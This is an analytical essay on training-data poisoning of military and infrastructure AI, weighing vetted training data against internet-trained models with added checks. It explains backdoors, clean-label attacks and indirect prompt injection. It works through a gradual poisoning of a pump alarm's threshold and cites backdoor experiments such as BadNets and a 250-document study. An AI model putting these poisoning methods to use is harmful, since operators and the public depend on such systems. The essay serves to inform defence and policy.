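# Training-data poisoning in military and critical-infrastructure AI, and the case for vetted data

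## What training-data poisoning is and how it changes a model

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or relabels some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into the computer that runs the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

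Training-data poisoning has since become a concern in defence and infrastructure policy, because armed forces, utilities and hospitals now run models whose training data they did not collect. The general language models among them learn mostly from a web-scraped corpus, a training set that software gathers automatically from public web pages. Outsiders can write or edit many of those pages. Some people therefore want models for sensitive work to learn only from vetted data, meaning data that comes from a known source and has been checked before training. Others would keep the internet-trained models and add checks around them, or limit what any model may decide, whatever its training data.

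### How a model learns, and where its data enters

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. In the simplest case each training example is a pair: an input x (a photograph, a row of sensor readings) and a label y, the answer that the model should give. Training searches for the parameters θ that make the total error over all n examples as small as possible:

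minimise over θ: loss(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + loss(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)

Here f_θ(x) is the model's answer, and the loss measures how far it is from the label. The computer starts with arbitrary parameters and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. The rule the model ends up following comes from minimizing the sum, and nobody writes it down. The sum doesn't include who supplied an example or whether its label is true. An attacker who slips in fifty examples adds fifty terms to the sum, and training fits them along with the rest.

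Language models are trained in several rounds. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large general corpus. The next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a page supplies both the input and the label. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may require 11 trillion tokens of training data. Developers scrape the web because few other sources provide that much text, and no staff could read it all before training.

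Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable product. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate, other people compare answers, and further training rewards the kind of answer they preferred. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining data and are usually prepared carefully. But Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that their narrowness also makes them easier to influence.

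Models that classify images or sensor data mostly depend on labelling, which pretraining on text does not require. Analysts, contractors, paid crowd workers or software attach the correct answer to each example. A dishonest labeller can poison the data by attaching wrong answers, without any control over the images themselves.

Some models also keep learning after deployment. Engineers often retrain cyberattack detectors in industrial control systems on the plant's operating data, because normal readings shift as machinery wears. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating signals from corrupted sensors during the retraining period. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

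In the real-world incidents that Vassilev and colleagues record, attackers also relied on a released model continuing to learn from strangers. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it update from its conversations; users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that classifiers would mislabel that family. Poisoning at the earlier stages is less well documented. Hershkovitz says that such attacks "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs" (large language models), although the summary of the same memorandum calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The two statements are consistent only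 if the summary refers to the wider field, which includes those continuously updated systems.

### What does not count as poisoning

Poisoning happens during training, but people often use the term for attacks that happen afterwards. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the model without changing the model itself. NIST gives the example of stray road markings that mislead a driverless car, potentially into oncoming traffic. A U.S. Naval Institute article warning the American military about poisoned datasets offers two examples as proof that poisoning is real, but both are evasion attacks. In one, a Chinese firm got a Tesla to drive into oncoming traffic, and in the other, a Google image system mistook turtles for rifles. Nobody had tampered with the training data in either case, so even perfectly vetted data would not have prevented them.

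Language models have their own version of the problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the finished model reads while working. Hershkovitz defines data poisoning broadly, to include the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories", among them those that a finished system consults. Vassilev and colleagues treat data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks. Their distinction is more useful for a debate about training data, because vetting a training set does not protect a model from instructions hidden in a page it reads later. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, for instance by offering a tampered model for download.

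Poisoned data differs from ordinary bad data in intent. A badly calibrated gauge that reads high for a month distorts a model in the same way as a saboteur who enters the same numbers. But a saboteur can choose the most damaging data to change and disguise the changes, so quality checks designed for honest mistakes can miss them. A model's reliability can also change without an attack. In December 2025, nine cyber-security and intelligence bodies, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They identify the drift of process models over time as a significant risk in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches.

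### A pump alarm, worked by hand

The effect is easiest to follow in a model with only two parameters. Suppose an alarm on a pump sensor fires whenever a reading exceeds the mean of the training readings plus three standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their mean). The plant trains the alarm on 1,000 clean readings with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, so the threshold is 50 + 3 × 2 = 56.

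An attacker now adds 50 readings of 60. The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, is 50. The poison rate, their share of the training data, is 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%. The parameters change as follows:

- The mean becomes (1,000 × 50 + 50 × 60) / 1,050 = 50.48.
- The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes [1,000 × (2² + 0.48²) + 50 × 9.52²] / 1,050, or about 8.34. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.89.
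- The threshold becomes 50.48 + 3 × 2.89, or about 59.1.

A reading of 58 is four standard deviations above the mean of the clean data. It would have set off the original alarm, but it no longer triggers one. The mean has moved by less than half a unit. Almost all of the change comes from the wider spread, because the variance squares each reading's distance from the mean, which gives a few distant values great weight.

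An alert engineer would catch this version, since every poisoned reading lies above the old threshold of 56 and the old alarm could screen them out. A patient attacker can avoid this if the plant periodically retrains on all the readings that raised no alarm. The attacker first adds 50 readings of 55.9, which pass, and the next retraining raises the threshold to about 57.2. Fifty more readings of 57.2 also pass and raise it to about 58.7. A reading of 58 again raises no alarm, and none of the poisoned readings raised one when they were added. The Naval Institute article mentions "boiling frog attacks", the usual name for this gradual method.

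### What attackers aim for, and the means they use

Some attackers only want to make the model useless. In the pump alarm example, if the attacker adds 1,000 readings of exactly 50, the standard deviation falls to 1.41 and the threshold to 54.2. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, false alarms rise from about one reading in 740 to one in 59, and the operators will soon stop responding. This attack takes as many poisoned readings as clean ones. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks of this type availability attacks, and note that crude ones may need a large percentage of poisoned samples and usually show up in ordinary performance figures.

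A targeted attack aims to cause an error on one input or a small group of inputs without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. A poisoned malware detector, for example, might miss one family of malicious software and catch everything else. The boundary of this category is not always clear. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack on retrained industrial detectors as an availability attack, although its purpose is to let one kind of event go undetected. The raised pump threshold has the same effect.

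A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a file path or a visual mark. A backdoor takes more work because the attacker must get the poisoned examples into training and later put the trigger in front of the finished model, but it lets the attacker choose when the fault appears.

An attacker can pursue any of these aims with false labels. The simplest method, label flipping, changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone, so that photographs of one vehicle are labelled as another. A reviewer who compares images with labels can spot it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead alters the inputs, and every label is correct. The Naval Institute article describes a scenario that students at Texas A&M University investigated. The attacker adds a pixel pattern, invisible to the eye, to some correctly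 labelled training images of stop signs. The network learns to associate the pattern with stopping. Later the attacker places the pattern on a speed-limit sign, and a self-driving car brakes on the highway.

Clean-label attacks suit an outsider who can submit examples but can't control their labels. This is the usual situation in malware detection, where anyone can upload a file and antivirus software labels it. Vassilev and colleagues say that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but make more realistic assumptions about the attacker's access. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey the published attacks in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* and find that most backdoors combine a trigger in the input with a false label.

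### Why a backdoor passes an ordinary test

Before accepting a model, a buyer normally measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. If a share q of those test examples contains the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

An attacker picks a trigger that does not occur by chance, so the test data does not contain it. The model could misclassify every input with the trigger and still get the same test score.

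A sabotaged model can still be accurate on clean data if it has enough parameters. The pump alarm has only two, so any poison shifts its threshold for every reading. A deep neural network has millions of parameters or more, and because the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, the poisoned terms in the training sum hardly conflict with the clean ones. The search can therefore find parameters that fit both. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that large networks can memorise poisoned samples without significantly degrading performance on benign ones.

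Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the first backdoor experiments in *BadNets*, using image classifiers that are small and old by today's standards. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and added copies of training images with a small bright mark (a single pixel in one version) in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the originals. They changed each copy's label to the next digit up. On clean test digits, the poisoned network made errors 0.48% of the time, against 0.50% for a network trained only on the original data. On marked digits, it gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time. The poisoned network had developed filters (small pattern detectors in its first layer) dedicated to detecting the mark.

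They then repeated the attack on a road-sign detector trained on 8,612 images of American signs, pasting a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto images of stop signs and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned network, but it classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

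The average accuracy figures make the attack look harder to detect than the detailed results do. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the backdoor's trigger was a yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A tester who checked each class would have had reason to suspect a problem. Gu and colleagues also assumed a powerful attacker, a dishonest supplier who handles all of the customer's training. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings before the attack would work. They reported success on the digits with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set, a share no attacker could realistically reach in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Their result shows that a network can contain a backdoor and still pass its acceptance test, but it doesn't establish how little access an attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues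 say that attacks on generative models may need only a relatively small portion of the dataset.

### The two families of system in the debate

People who write about military and infrastructure AI often conflate two kinds of model that get their data from very different places. Narrow models answer one type of question about one type of data, such as whether a radar image shows a tank or whether a bearing is about to fail. General language models read and write text on almost any subject. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line between predictive and generative AI, and in March 2025 they found that predictive AI was still dominant in industry.

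| | Narrow sensor or process model | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Target recognition; detection of equipment faults and network intrusions | Summaries and analysis of reports, planning, code, office work |
| Main training data | The owner's or a contractor's images, sensor logs and network traffic | Web-scraped corpora, with other large text collections |
| Source of the labels | Analysts, engineers, contractors, other software | The text itself in pretraining; paid writers and raters in post-training |
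| Data that comes later | Readings from the equipment in service | The user organisation's own documents, if it trains the model further |

The narrow models have some protection from outsiders because the public cannot write to a navy's sonar archive or a utility's sensor logs. Two practices weaken that protection. The first is retraining models in service, which lets anyone who can influence the equipment or the network also influence the next round of training. The second is starting from a model that somebody else has trained. Engineers usually build an image classifier by downloading a general one and retraining part of it on their own pictures, and Gu and colleagues found this was already common in 2017.

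The researchers also retrained the final layers of their poisoned sign detector on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while an unpoisoned network lost under three points from the same trigger. Part of the backdoor therefore carried over, but it now caused scattered mistakes instead of the specific answer an attacker would choose. The 25% drop in accuracy that the paper highlights comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by hand, something an attacker who controls only data cannot do.

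Organisations that use a language model have rarely seen its pretraining data. A few developers train the large base models and many customers build on each one, so a fault in one base model can reach both an army's planning staff and a water company's help desk. The size of the data also changes what vetting could mean, because an engineer can plot a thousand pump readings on one screen and look at every point, but nobody can do that with 11 trillion tokens.

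The families also differ in how an attacker would deliver a trigger. For a target-recognition model, a painted mark on a vehicle roof would be enough, because the enemy can put it in front of the camera. To trigger a fault detector inside a closed plant, an intruder would already need to control a sensor. A language model's trigger would be in text, and an analyst who asks the model to summarise captured documents or foreign news may paste it in without knowing.

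## The case for training sensitive models only on vetted data

In spring 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, told a conference that any commercial language model "that is learning from the internet, is poisoned today". According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she proposed training a language model on a trusted, verified military dataset inside a firewalled network. She recommended a network at Impact Level 5 or 6, the Pentagon's security ratings for systems that hold sensitive and classified data.

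Swanson thought chatbots were a smaller, fixable problem. She worried more about what she called "regular" AI, the algorithms that soldiers will use to make decisions in battle, because bad data does far more harm there. Many of these algorithms are narrow models trained on the military's own data. She did not believe anyone had poisoned the Army's data yet, but she wanted to know how an enemy of comparable strength might do it in a war.

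The case for vetted data can rest on the claim that nobody can show an internet-trained model to be clean. That is a weaker claim than "poisoned today," which goes beyond the evidence. Breaking Defense reported that remark alongside chatbots' tendency to absorb misinformation and racism, but such material is ordinary bad data unless somebody planted it, and Hershkovitz found that attacks on deployed language models were still largely theoretical. Still, a model with a backdoor passes an ordinary acceptance test. Swanson complained that AI is hard to test in any case, because it does not reliably give the same output for the same input, as conventional software does. If tests of the finished model can't show whether it is clean, the buyer has to rely on knowing what data it was trained on.

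The stakes are easiest to see when nobody can correct a model's mistake. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes an attack drone that loses its communications near enemy lines and must use its own data to navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage.

That article, from December 2024, is nonetheless milder than her conference remarks. It sets out a framework with three layers of protection, from basic measures for tools that could do little harm to state-of-the-art defences for models that "cannot be compromised". Swanson advised program managers to use the fewest measures that reduce the risk to a reasonable level. She also mentioned research into removing "Trojaned" data from public and crowdsourced datasets, which suggests the Army does not intend to stop using them. The Army could still require that models in the top layer be trained only on vetted data, but the article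 includes no such requirement.

### What the Army built

Swanson had hoped to have a language model at Impact Level 5 by the summer of 2024. That October she launched a pilot called #CalibrateAI. The U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024) describes an off-the-shelf commercial tool, running at Impact Level 5, that answers questions using curated sets of documents and cites them. A month later the pilot joined a wider trial of commercial products, according to Swanson's *#CalibrateAI/Project Athena Update* (2024). The Army was assembling libraries of its own documents for these products to base their answers on.

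This appears to be what became of the planned secure model. The Army got the secure network but not the verified training set. It curated the documents that a model consults when answering, but left the training data to the supplier. Consulting curated documents does not change a model's parameters, so any backdoor from pretraining remains. Curation does make it harder for an outsider to get a trigger into the model's input, at least until a user pastes in text from elsewhere.

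Later systems went further in the same direction. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (U.S. Army, 2025) announced an Impact Level 5 platform that draws on models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and several open-source models, under a contract worth up to $49 million. A month later, the Pentagon's AI office added $10 million to extend the platform to combatant commands, according to *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (Breaking Defense, 2025). By January 2026, the platform offered more than 23 industry models, according to *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (DefenseScoop, 2026). CamoGPT, the Army's own system for answering questions from its doctrine and training materials, had gone back to being a research project. The whole Army could also use GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform whose commercial products DefenseScoop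 described as relying more on non-military, internet-sourced data.

These models fit Swanson's 2024 description of poisoned models. Much of the work is clerical, and she thinks office tools need less protection. The Army says, for example, that the workspace helped it update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. But the launch announcement also promised versions for classified networks, where a mistake could do more harm.

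Project Linchpin, which Swanson called the Army's flagship AI program, was for the battlefield algorithms that worried her most. The U.S. Army's *Project Linchpin* (2024) describes the program's mission as setting standards, establishing trusted training environments and bringing in competing industry suppliers. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon’s new Project Linchpin* (2025) describes a planned pipeline in which the Army would collect and validate data from intelligence, cyber and electronic-warfare sensors, train models on it in a secure environment, send them to the field and monitor how they performed.

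Linchpin's most demanding idea was an "AI bill of materials", modelled on the lists of components that software suppliers already provide. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), it was to cover:

- the software used to build and validate the model;
- the model's design, training data, settings and intended use;
- the "lineage and pedigree" of the data.

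Suppliers objected that such a list would expose their intellectual property, and the Army dropped the idea on 22 April 2024, as Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reported. Young Bang, the official who had proposed the list, said the Army would instead ask for a summary card, "like a baseball card", with a few facts about the algorithm. Bang also said that poisoned data is easier to keep out when the model comes from an environment the government owns. He still rejected building models in-house because he expected industry to develop better algorithms, which the Army could then check and retrain on its own data.

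Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, reported that the Army would consolidate Linchpin under its next-generation command network. Brigadier General Kevin Chaney said in October 2025 that the project would probably get a new name, but he did not expect the Army to abandon the capability. The network's designers want to add new models rapidly and let soldiers fine-tune them in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Fine-tuning in the field brings in training data that the Army may have little time to vet. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams continuously scan new software as it joins the network. A scan for flaws in code would miss poisoning, though, because a poisoned model can run on the same code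 as a clean one.

### The traceability argument

*Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, made a more careful version of the case in October 2024. Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Myers West co-directs, and Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation. They examined the military use of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies sell to many kinds of customer, mainly for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets.

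Khlaaf and colleagues start from traceability, an existing requirement in military and safety-critical engineering, which they define as "tracking and documenting all artifacts throughout development and manufacturing processes". Its purpose is to guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of the pipeline. For AI, those records have to include the data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a model's software and chips are familiar components with established review procedures, whereas its behaviour comes from what it has learned. The training data therefore serves the purpose that a written specification serves for an ordinary machine.

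Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models cannot meet this requirement because much of their data comes from unknown sources on the web, where experiments suggest that outsiders can plant poisoned data. The labour behind post-training is also hard to trace, and a dishonest rater can score answers in ways that degrade the model, either in general or on a chosen subject. They also cite attacks that change the order in which a model sees its data. Debates about human control of weapons usually concern the person who supervises the final decision, and they point out that these debates leave out the workers who shaped the model earlier.

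The paper says that attackers could bypass any fine-tuning or guardrails the military added to repair a commercial model. This is the weakest part of the argument. The main evidence for this claim is research on crafted inputs that defeat many different models. Such inputs are evasion attacks, so the research doesn't establish that a backdoor from pretraining would survive further training, which would have to be tested separately.

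Khlaaf and colleagues conclude cautiously, writing of a "potential need to separate" commercial models from military ones and saying that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems. They cite Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The paper also gives a reason for separation that does not depend on poisoning. Web data includes personal information, and an adversary who queries a commercial model might extract some of it and use it to find targets. According to the AI Now Institute, West has also said that mixing such information with military applications is too risky. Traceability would not remove this danger, because a fully documented dataset can still contain citizens' photographs.

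Khlaaf and colleagues do not present military-exclusive models as a cure, since such models would still make the errors that neural networks make, and attackers could still extract training data by observing their outputs. Extraction may even be worse for a military model, since the leaked data could be secret. The researchers therefore ask policymakers to first assess whether anyone can develop such models without building on commercial sources, whether the models would be more accurate, and whether they would protect sensitive intelligence.

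However, the paper calls for mandatory traceability in any AI-based military system without waiting for that assessment. If commercial foundation models cannot be traced, as the paper also argues, a strict mandate would rule them out whatever the assessment found. If military-exclusive models then proved impossible to build, the armed forces would have no foundation models. The paper comes close to accepting this outcome when it warns that the risks may be out of proportion to any benefit. Someone who wants to keep using foundation models has to reject a premise, most plausibly that traceability must cover every piece of training data.

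Public statements since then have mostly repeated the worry, and prominent calls from 2025 or 2026 to train only on vetted data are hard to find. In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States was "particularly vulnerable" because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets, but his main proposal was to poison adversaries' models. Khlaaf herself criticised four Pentagon contracts for commercial frontier models, but her objection was that proper testing takes much longer than the contracts' timescale, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. In April 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the Pentagon's growing dependence on private software not originally designed for military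 use, according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

### The precedent in nuclear engineering

Appendix B to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations requires licensees to keep safety-related materials and components traceable throughout fabrication, installation and use. They can identify a part by its serial number, part number or heat number, which refers to the batch of molten metal it came from. If a batch is found to be defective, the plant can look up every fitting made from it.

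A comparable record for AI would let a developer who discovers a poisoned source find every example that came from it and every model trained on those examples. Fixing those models would cost more than replacing a bad pipe fitting, though, because a bad example's influence is spread across a model's parameters, and the only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without that example.

US nuclear rules let a plant use an ordinary commercial part in a safety system once somebody has inspected or tested the characteristics its safety function depends on, so the nuclear precedent does not support a ban on commercial suppliers. A defender of internet-trained models could ask for the same treatment, but someone testing a model for a backdoor does not know the trigger, whereas an inspector knows which properties of a valve to measure.

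Army researchers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey have asked industry for reliable ways to certify AI "even without traditional software traceability", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance*. If they find one, the traceability argument for vetted data would be much weaker.

### What "vetted" can mean

People who ask for vetted data may be asking for any of three things, and meeting one of them does not guarantee the others.

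| Demand | What the developer must do | Where it appears | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known source | Record who made each item and who has handled it since | The abandoned AI bill of materials; Khlaaf and colleagues | False data from a supplier whom the developer trusts |
| Checked content | Examine the examples before training | Swanson's "verified" dataset | Poison that looks normal, such as clean-label images |
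| No open web | Collect nothing from public web pages | Swanson's alternative to training on the open internet | Tampering by insiders, contractors or anyone who can influence a sensor |

A ban on web data would exclude a field manual that the Army publishes on its own website, even though its source is known and officers have checked its content. The ban could still allow an archive of old sensor recordings that was never online but has no record of who collected or labelled them. Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security & Defence that the Army's sensor data has historically been siloed, unlabelled or "dirty".

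Some web pages meet the requirement for a known source, because their publisher is identifiable and the developer can confirm that nobody has altered them since publication. The traceability argument therefore doesn't justify a ban on the whole open web. Allowing only those pages would still exclude a great deal of text, and how much capability the model loses would depend on how much suitable data remains.

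A loose version of these demands would achieve little, as the pump alarm in the previous section shows. The patient attacker's readings came from the plant's own sensor rather than the web, and each passed the only check. To notice the attack, the engineers would have needed a record of who had access to the sensor, or a check of all the new readings together.

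## The case for using internet-trained models with added checks

Supporters of internet-trained models accept that such a model may be poisoned but argue that armed forces should use it anyway, with added checks. They give three reasons. First, a language model gets its general ability from very large and varied training data, and the web is the main source of that data. Second, adversaries will use the best models they can get, so a military that settles for a weaker one gives up an advantage. Third, people can manage the risk by filtering the data, fine-tuning the model on trusted examples, giving it authoritative documents to answer from, testing it and restricting what it can access.

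An advocate of this view doesn't have to show that the model is clean, only that it is a better bet than the alternative. Suppose staff use a model for N tasks. Switching to a weaker, vetted model raises the share of tasks with a serious mistake by d, and each mistake costs h. The switch also lowers the probability of a successful backdoor attack by r, and such an attack would do damage H. The internet-trained model is the better choice when

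N × d × h > r × H

In an invented example with a million tasks, two extra mistakes per hundred, and $100 to correct each one, the left side is $2 million. If r is 1%, the internet-trained model is the better choice unless an attack would cost more than $200 million. A tool for drafting memos might well fall below that limit, but a system that helps to choose targets might not, because the attacker can wait to use the trigger until it would do the most damage. The true value of r is unknown, and much of the disagreement is about how small the added checks can make it.

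### What the Pentagon uses

In December 2025 the Department of War (the name an executive order gave the Department of Defense) opened a platform called GenAI.mil to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) described as supporting unclassified work at Impact Level 5. On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). More than two million people used the platform in one week that September, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

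Much of the work the military gives these models is paperwork. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) lists planning, policy, logistics and administration, and reports that officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This self-reported figure compares working with the platform to working without it, so it doesn't show how much smaller the gain would have been with a model trained on vetted data.

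In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that will deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). One stated purpose is to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". General language models may now help with the battlefield decisions that worried Swanson most, and the announcement sets no conditions on their training data.

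National policy makes commercial models the default but allows exceptions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Agencies may customise a commercial product or develop their own if security or the mission makes the commercial version unsuitable. An agency could use that exception to train a model only on vetted data.

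### Speed and competition

The department's main stated reason for this is speed. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race, concluded that "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

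A separate military model would struggle to meet that standard. Its developer would have to assemble, check and train on a better dataset whenever a commercial rival released a stronger model. The rule therefore favours internet-trained models even though it doesn't mention training data.

Officials also point to what rivals are doing. The White House memorandum describes competitors that use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which the strategy's defenders argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer said in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That remark was about calls to slow AI development,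 but the same argument would also apply to an army giving up web data while its rivals kept using it.

This is a good reason to have the strongest models somewhere in the force, but a weaker one to use them for every task, since many tasks don't need them. The appeal to rivals also holds only if adopting internet-trained models quickly is an advantage, and poisoning could make it a disadvantage. Major Conti, the Army lawyer mentioned in the previous section, proposed poisoning adversaries' models. If his plan would work, any army that rushed unchecked models into service, including the American army, would make itself more vulnerable to poisoning.

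The push for speed may also weaken the checks that are supposed to make these models acceptable. Hegseth's memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks". He could mean making tests faster or doing fewer of them. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But a model with a backdoor that no one has used yet would also do well on those measures.

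The White House memorandum is firmer about testing. It requires rigorous evaluation and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this with the Biden administration's reliance on voluntary testing through NIST. The new approach moves testing into the national security agencies, which may classify their methods, so outsiders might never learn whether the tests cover backdoors.

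### Grounding a model in trusted documents

The developer has to filter the pretraining data, and whether fine-tuning on trusted data removes a backdoor has to be tested by experiment. The customer has more control over grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents it is given at the time of use. Software splits a library of documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, it finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on them, often with references the user can open.

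Grounding works best against false facts. Suppose a model has learned the wrong pressure limit for a valve. If the software retrieves the right page of the current manual, the model has the correct figure in its input, and a careful engineer can check the reference. Grounding is less effective against a backdoor. If the user's question contains the trigger, the model may produce the attacker's answer even if the manual contradicts it.

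The Army's 2024 pilot drew its answers from curated documents. GenAI.mil also uses retrieval, but the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes the platform's version of Gemini as "web-grounded against Google Search". The department says this makes the answers reliable and greatly reduces hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried that using cached Google results by default could corrupt the platform's data.

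Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an attack in which someone plants a backdoor through the training data and then puts the trigger on particular websites. The model starts producing gibberish when it retrieves text from those sites. An attacker who can write web pages would control both the poisoned training data and the trigger. If the model could retrieve only from a vetted library, the attacker would need another way to activate the backdoor.

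Web grounding can also bring in ordinary propaganda, even without a backdoor. ExecutiveGov describes Atlantic Council research in which popular chatbots cited websites associated with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. Supplying a model with authoritative documents is a sound check, but a live search of the open web doesn't do that.

### Isolation and the use of several models

The Pentagon also restricts where its models run. According to Military Times, OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's environment and is not used to train its public models. Isolation protects sensitive information and could limit what a backdoor achieves, because a model cannot leak a file without a route out of the network. It gives less protection once the model can act for its users. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by July 2026 GenAI.mil supported more than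 100,000 custom agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent with permission to send messages or edit records gives an attacker more to exploit than a chatbot does.

Buying from several companies might help too. The Pentagon says it does this to avoid depending on one supplier, but staff could also put the same question to two models and investigate when the answers differ. This would expose a backdoor that only one of them had. It would fail if both developers had scraped the same poisoned pages, which is possible because they draw on the same web. The Pentagon doesn't seem to use its models this way. An official recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text-heavy work, so users are choosing one model for each task.

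### The defender's advantage

The best-developed security argument for internet-trained models comes from a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that as few as 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in the models they tested. Publishing this result might encourage attackers, but the researchers justified it by calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The defender can then respond to an attack that the attacker can no longer change.

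They also argued that the attacker's main problem has always been getting documents into a particular training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer. The poison would then still have to survive post-training and any defences aimed at it.

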